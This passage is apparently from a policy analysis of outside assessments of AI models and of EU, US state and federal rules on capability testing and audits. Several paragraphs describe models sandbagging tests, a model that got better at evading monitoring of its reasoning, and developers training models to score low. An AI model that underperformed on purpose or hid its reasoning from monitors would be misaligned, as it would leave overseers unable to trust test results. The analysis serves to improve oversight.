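An agreement's scope determines which questions an assessor can answer. If METR finds no serious misbehaviour in the run it examines, that finding doesn't cover a smaller run, a specialised model or the next version. It also matters who chooses the sample. Suppose a company has 20 tests, four of them badly designed, and an assessor reviews ten. If the assessor picks the ten at random, it has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one bad test. If the company picks them, it can show ten good ones. The assessor could write the same favourable report in either case, so readers of Transluce's report should check how the two sides selected the tests it reviewed.

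A company's power to refuse access limits what the assessor itself can know. Apollo might see that a model's behaviour changed between two checkpoints and ask for the training data used in between, only for OpenAI to refuse because it considers the data a trade secret. Apollo could then report the change but would have to guess at the cause. Refusing access can do more damage than redacting, because an assessor that has seen the evidence can at least form a view and share it with readers.

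Redactions mainly limit what readers can check. If OpenAI removes the scores behind a critical conclusion, Apollo can still publish the conclusion, but OpenAI can dispute it and readers will have little basis for judging who is right. Apollo's attestation rule similarly limits how it can use what employees say. If an engineer told Apollo that a test stopped early because of a launch date, Apollo would have to find the schedule or persuade OpenAI to confirm the story before publishing it. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep the best evidence about a tester's reasons out of the report.

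The right to report refusals partly makes up for these limits. If Transluce writes that it asked for a test's results and OpenAI declined, readers know which results are missing, and OpenAI has to explain itself. How much readers can infer from the refusal depends on how often an honest company would refuse.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some test records contain evidence of a serious shortfall. A company with such evidence refuses to show the records 60% of the time, and a company without it refuses 20% of the time, to protect its secrets. After a refusal, the chance of a shortfall rises to

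(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

If companies with nothing to hide refuse half the time, the chance rises only to about 12%, and the reader learns almost nothing from the refusal. OpenAI's permitted reasons for withholding information from Apollo are broad, since intellectual property could cover much of what happens inside an AI company. Its promise not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable helps only if somebody can tell its real reason. Readers would learn more from each refusal if the permitted reasons were narrower.

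Assessors also have to know what to ask for. They can't request a document they have never heard of, so they would have no refusal to report, which is another reason critics want open conversations and access to Slack. Transluce plans to disclose its refused requests in its final report, so the public may learn of a refusal weeks after that knowledge could have influenced the work. Until then, Transluce can take the matter to the board committee.

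### What the pilot could reveal about capability tests

An assessor could do everything in these agreements without learning whether OpenAI's danger ratings are right. Those ratings still matter because, although OpenAI has already rated its strongest models "Critical" in cybersecurity, it has not yet rated a model "Critical" in biology or AI self-improvement. Thezvi reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the first released model to reach that level, and that the GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse on some biology tests. He worried about evaluation awareness and sandbagging, though mostly as a general concern. A small drop in a score can easily be chance. But none of the four assessors is assigned to check how hard OpenAI tries to find out whether a model has reached "Critical" in either area.

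METR's first assessment comes closest. It includes elicitation experiments, which METR will use to look for misbehaviour but which can also draw out abilities. METR can also sample checkpoints from a single training run, so it would have earlier versions for comparison, which UK AISI's auditors lacked. If a model solved 45% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training and 28% at the end, METR would have good reason to ask whether later training had damaged the ability, taught the model to refuse or taught it to hide what it could do. Fine-tuning the final version on a few good answers would help METR distinguish between these explanations, but the published description of its access doesn't include fine-tuning.

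Apollo's access to training data could help identify a developer that had trained its model to score low. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, who argued that only training data and test records can show whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a test of shutdown resistance. Such records could also show whether a developer trained a model to do badly on a hacking test. However, Apollo's agreement covers only the data needed for its questions about subversion, so it would have to persuade OpenAI that the records were relevant to those questions.

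Apollo's fourth question is relevant to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately fails a test. If the model writes out its plan to fail, a tester who reads its reasoning might notice. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some of OpenAI's tests. If Apollo finds that people would often miss such plans, a low capability score will be weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability, and OpenAI will have more reason to fine-tune its models before trusting their scores.

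Transluce might find careless testing. If the transcripts it receives include capability tests, it could spot refusals that OpenAI had counted as failures, or software errors that stopped a model partway through a test. Transluce mainly examines alignment tests, and weaknesses in those wouldn't prove that OpenAI's capability tests were weak too. But they would be a good reason for Transluce to ask for the capability tests next, and under its terms the public would learn whether OpenAI had agreed.

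## Laws and agreements that call for thorough testing or outside audits

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which outsiders to admit and what to show them, and either could end its arrangement. A law can take those choices away from developers. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois adopted rules for companies that develop the most powerful models. Members of Congress introduced a national bill, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Most of the American rules require a developer to keep its own promises. The European rules set a standard for how hard a developer must try to bring out a model's abilities, so they are the most likely to catch one that tested too little.

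### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model that carries "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. In an accompanying statement, the people who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under this chapter.

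Under Appendix 3.2, signatories promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques such as fine-tuning, scaffolding, prompting and extra computing time. The techniques must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation that the relevant attackers could manage, and give the model tools like those its customers will use. This is close to Redwood Research's condition for an upper bound, that testers do at least as well as the people they stand in for.

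The Code's glossary treats sandbagging as something a model does and has no separate term for a developer that trains its model to score low. Such a developer would still be failing to minimise under-elicitation, so regulators could object to a weak test without proving that anyone wanted a low score.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin has to allow for under-elicitation, among other uncertainties. In the earlier condition for being below a threshold, s + g < T, under-elicitation is the gap g. The Code doesn't set a size for the margin, but the developer has to defend its margin to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

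Internal and external testing teams must have "adequate access" to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", access to its internal activity, raw outputs, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. A developer therefore can't refuse access just because it is inconvenient. But the developer first judges what is necessary, and may consider the danger of leaks.

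The Code describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, which is longer than METR had with o3. Testing teams must also have enough computing power, and engineers to find software bugs and refusals that lower scores.

Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless one of two exceptions applies. A developer can go without them if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the old one, apart from small differences, on light tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect more risk. This second exception gives developers another reason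 to want a low score. The light tests are meant to meet the Code's standards, but the developer runs them and justifies the exemption to the AI Office afterwards.

The AI Office must receive a report on each model by the time it goes on sale, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later. The report must describe how the testers elicited the model's capabilities and what access and resources they had. It must also include at least five random samples from every relevant test, and the office can ask for more. Five may not be enough to reveal a fault in the testing. If a software fault spoiled 10% of the attempts in a test, five random samples would include a spoiled one 41% of the time, and 50 would do so more than 99% of the time.

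Signatories also have to record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show these records to the AI Office on request. The records could help officials tell whether testing stopped for lack of time or out of carelessness, if they include who decided to stop and why.

Under the Code, once a model is on sale, its developer must give suitable outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its reasoning and its least restricted version. The developer normally can't block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. OpenAI's contracts with assessors are much stricter, requiring written approval before publication. But the Code's limit applies to research done after release, and there is no equivalent deadline for evaluators who test before release.

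The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so companies can't yet know what it will accept as state-of-the-art elicitation.

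The public can't easily judge this either, because companies have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where that helps with the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's standard with what eight developers had reported about their elicitation, such as flexible limits on how much text a model could produce in hacking tests. A developer may have done more than it reported, so such a comparison can reveal gaps in disclosure more reliably than gaps in testing.

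### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a policy for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved in them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require audits or set a standard for eliciting a model's capabilities.

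New York's RAISE Act is similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York also requires a single independent audit. That seems to be a mistake, since the law firm DLA Piper (2026) found that Illinois has the only US AI law that requires an outside audit.

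The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to the same group of large developers and requires each to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Faculty's owner, Accenture, runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and the law's definitions don't make clear whether that would count as a financial interest.

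The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but it must explain each kind of redaction. Even the state's emergency agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted version. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the penalties match New York's and only the attorney general can seek them. The penalties are much smaller than the $45 million that the invented company saves by not testing.

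Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in these states as well as elsewhere. If so, the Illinois audit will have effects well beyond the state.

### How a compliance audit can pass a weak test

Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the Illinois audit as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. But the company itself decides what those processes are meant to do.

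The company with 100 hacking tasks, whose model scored 35% after three weeks of testing and would have scored 60% after two more months, could still pass an audit. Suppose its framework promises to test every model for hacking before release and to add safeguards if the model solves half the tasks. An auditor would find the policy, the test log, the score of 35% and a release decision that followed from it, and would conclude that the company kept its promise. Even if the auditor read a message in which a tester asked for two more months, refusing that request would not count as a deviation, because the company never promised the extra time.

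If the framework had promised fine-tuning, the same auditor would have had to report that it was missing. The more a company promises, the more criticism a compliance audit exposes it to, so lawyers may advise it to promise less. For example, an auditor could have asked OpenAI for the tests of fine-tuned models that its Preparedness Framework promised, but would have had no grounds to do so after the framework changed in 2025. Illinois requires developers to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, so outsiders would at least notice a retreat like this.

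Compliance is also a poor measure of how much a lapse matters. An auditor of Anthropic in 2024 could have reported both that the company finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. The missing techniques mattered more to the accuracy of the scores than the delay did.

An auditor of test quality would start with the model and the threats it poses. It would ask whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether the testers used the best available scaffold, whether scores were still rising when testing stopped, and whether fine-tuning would change the result. It might also rerun some tests. In the example, the auditor could report that the 35% figure was too uncertain to support a release, regardless of what the company had promised in its framework.

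The Illinois law offers some protection against under-testing, because a company that skipped a test it had promised would have to account for it. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If those standards come to include minimum levels of elicitation, companies that adopt them will have to meet those levels, and auditors can check whether they do.

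The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would probably cover deliberate concealment, such as training a model to score low and then publishing the score. A company that honestly reported the results of a weak test would be safe, because the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The auditor is still unlikely to discover concealment. It is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for checking compliance, but the law doesn't mention interviews with staff or a right to run or fine-tune the model.

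### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, combines both kinds of audit. It would require a yearly compliance audit of "large" developers, much like the one in Illinois. "Very large" developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The IVO would have to report at least every six months.

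The developer would choose its own IVO but would have to give it timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. The IVO would send its full report to the department and the developer at the same time, and would have to disclose any material limits on its access. If an official thought a redaction in the public version went too far, the department could read the full text and rule on the redaction. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce the IVO's findings. Violations would cost up to $1 million each, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a 45-day violation could cost as much as the invented company saves.

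The bill sets no standard for elicitation, but its test of adequacy depends on one. An IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it can't do that if the model's scores are far too low. An applicant for a licence must describe its benchmarks and methods and how it will keep them up to date. The department must write minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to require fine-tuning or a record of the elicitation. Otherwise, an IVO could review a company's procedures carefully but accept its scores without checking them.

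The IVO would have mixed incentives. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safeguarded, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. This gives it a reason to doubt reassuring test scores. But the bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct, so a careless IVO would face little risk of victims suing it successfully.

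Timing is another weakness, because a six-monthly report could arrive well after a model's release, whereas the EU Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on sale. An IVO that concluded that newly emerged abilities had invalidated an earlier finding would have to report this within seven days.

Members of both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action beyond referral to House committees. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. It would also bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors. If it passed, other states probably couldn't copy the Illinois audit or add a stronger one that checks the quality of tests.

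### Voluntary verification in California and at the White House

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), creates a voluntary framework for outside verification. According to the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, the framework starts on 1 January, and the state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for the expertise and methods of independent verification organizations (IVOs). The governor signed AB 1405 at the same time, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

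According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 had minimum standards for whether a system meets legal requirements, and advanced standards for whether it substantially exceeds them and reflects emerging best practice. That distinction would have been useful because a compliance audit checks only the minimum standards. Whatever standards the agency adopts, a developer that wants to avoid a high score can choose not to apply, so the framework will mainly help companies that already want to prove they test well.

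Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), though President Trump called it "morally binding". A company can have sound controls and an outside auditor and still stop its capability tests after a week. The accord may have more effect by encouraging companies to give outside assessors access, since OpenAI linked the accord to its pilot with four assessors.

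The tables set these rules side by side. A dash marks a term that the law or published accounts leave open.

| Rule | Developers covered | What it checks | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Quality of tests, safety margin, safeguards | 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
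| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Compliance with the company's framework | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Compliance, with a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
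| FRONTIER Act (bill), large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Compliance, with a yearly audit | $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Adequacy, at least every six months | $1 million per violation per day | One year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets a licence |
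| California SB 813 | Volunteers | Standards still to come | – | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Internal controls | None | September 2026 |

| Rule with outside assessors | Who picks and pays them | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developer picks; no financial dependence on the developer | The model, information, computing power, usually 20 business days | Full report to the AI Office, public summary where needed |
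| Illinois SB 315 | Developer picks and pays | Necessary materials, unredacted | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer picks and pays | Materials, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Developer picks a licensed IVO | Materials, staff and systems | Full report to the Commerce Department, redacted report to the public |
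| California SB 813 | Developer decides whether to use an IVO | – | – |
| White House accord | – | – | – |

Under the revenue tests, a company that spent billions on training but sold almost nothing would be exempt from the main duties in Illinois and both audits in the federal bill, however capable its models were.

### The case against mandatory audits

Few people can do this work. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. As an illustration, if each model needed outside tests for the four risks the EU Code specifies (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and manipulation), and three people spent 20 business days on each risk, one model would take 240 person-days. Thirty models would occupy about 33 specialists for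 a year, and 200 models would occupy about 218. Regulators need such people too. Those who led the Code's drafting supported a call for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit, and warned that its hiring rules put it at a disadvantage.

The shortage of outside evaluators can exempt developers from a duty to use them, or delay that duty. Under the EU Code, a developer that searches for outside evaluators and fails to find any can go without them, and the federal bill's adequacy assessments wouldn't begin until a licensed IVO had room for a client. Supporters reply that requiring assessments creates a profession to carry them out. A member of the Carnegie Endowment's technology team, quoted by Capitol Releases, expects federal third-party evaluation to build capacity outside government quickly. Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare, and the federal bill would require Congress's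 auditors to report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand. The supporters' reply is fairly convincing for compliance audits, since accountants and lawyers can learn to check records. People who can get better performance from a leading model than its own developer did will remain scarce for longer, because developers are competing to hire them.

Critics can also point out that the methods are immature. UK AISI's blue team misjudged most of its models despite having full access to their weights, and METR couldn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon reliably. A certificate based on such methods might reassure the public more than it should. But an auditor could still judge how hard the developer looked for hidden abilities, using an elicitation record like the one Goemans and colleagues propose. A legislature could require auditors to report on that effort before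 there is a reliable way to detect those abilities.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit that can detect sloppy work would cost $1 million or more, and $1 million is about 0.2% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still objected to the audit provision. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the federal bill, responded to this kind of worry in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, saying the bill covers only the few companies building the most powerful models and spares start-ups. That will stay true only if the thresholds keep up with the industry. The leaders of the EU Code's drafting warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the European threshold. The federal bill would let officials raise its thresholds.

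The most serious objection is that audits can become box-ticking, because a company that passes an easy audit can use the result to deflect harder questions. The developer picks the auditor in Illinois and under both parts of the federal bill, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient even if its pay can't depend on the result. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal bill, welcomes the bill's yearly check on whether auditors remain independent of the AI industry as a lesson learned from finance. The check would reveal a general drift towards leniency, but only after developers had released models based on lenient audits. The regulator could address the incentive itself by assigning auditors or paying them from a levy on developers, but neither Illinois nor the federal bill provides for this.
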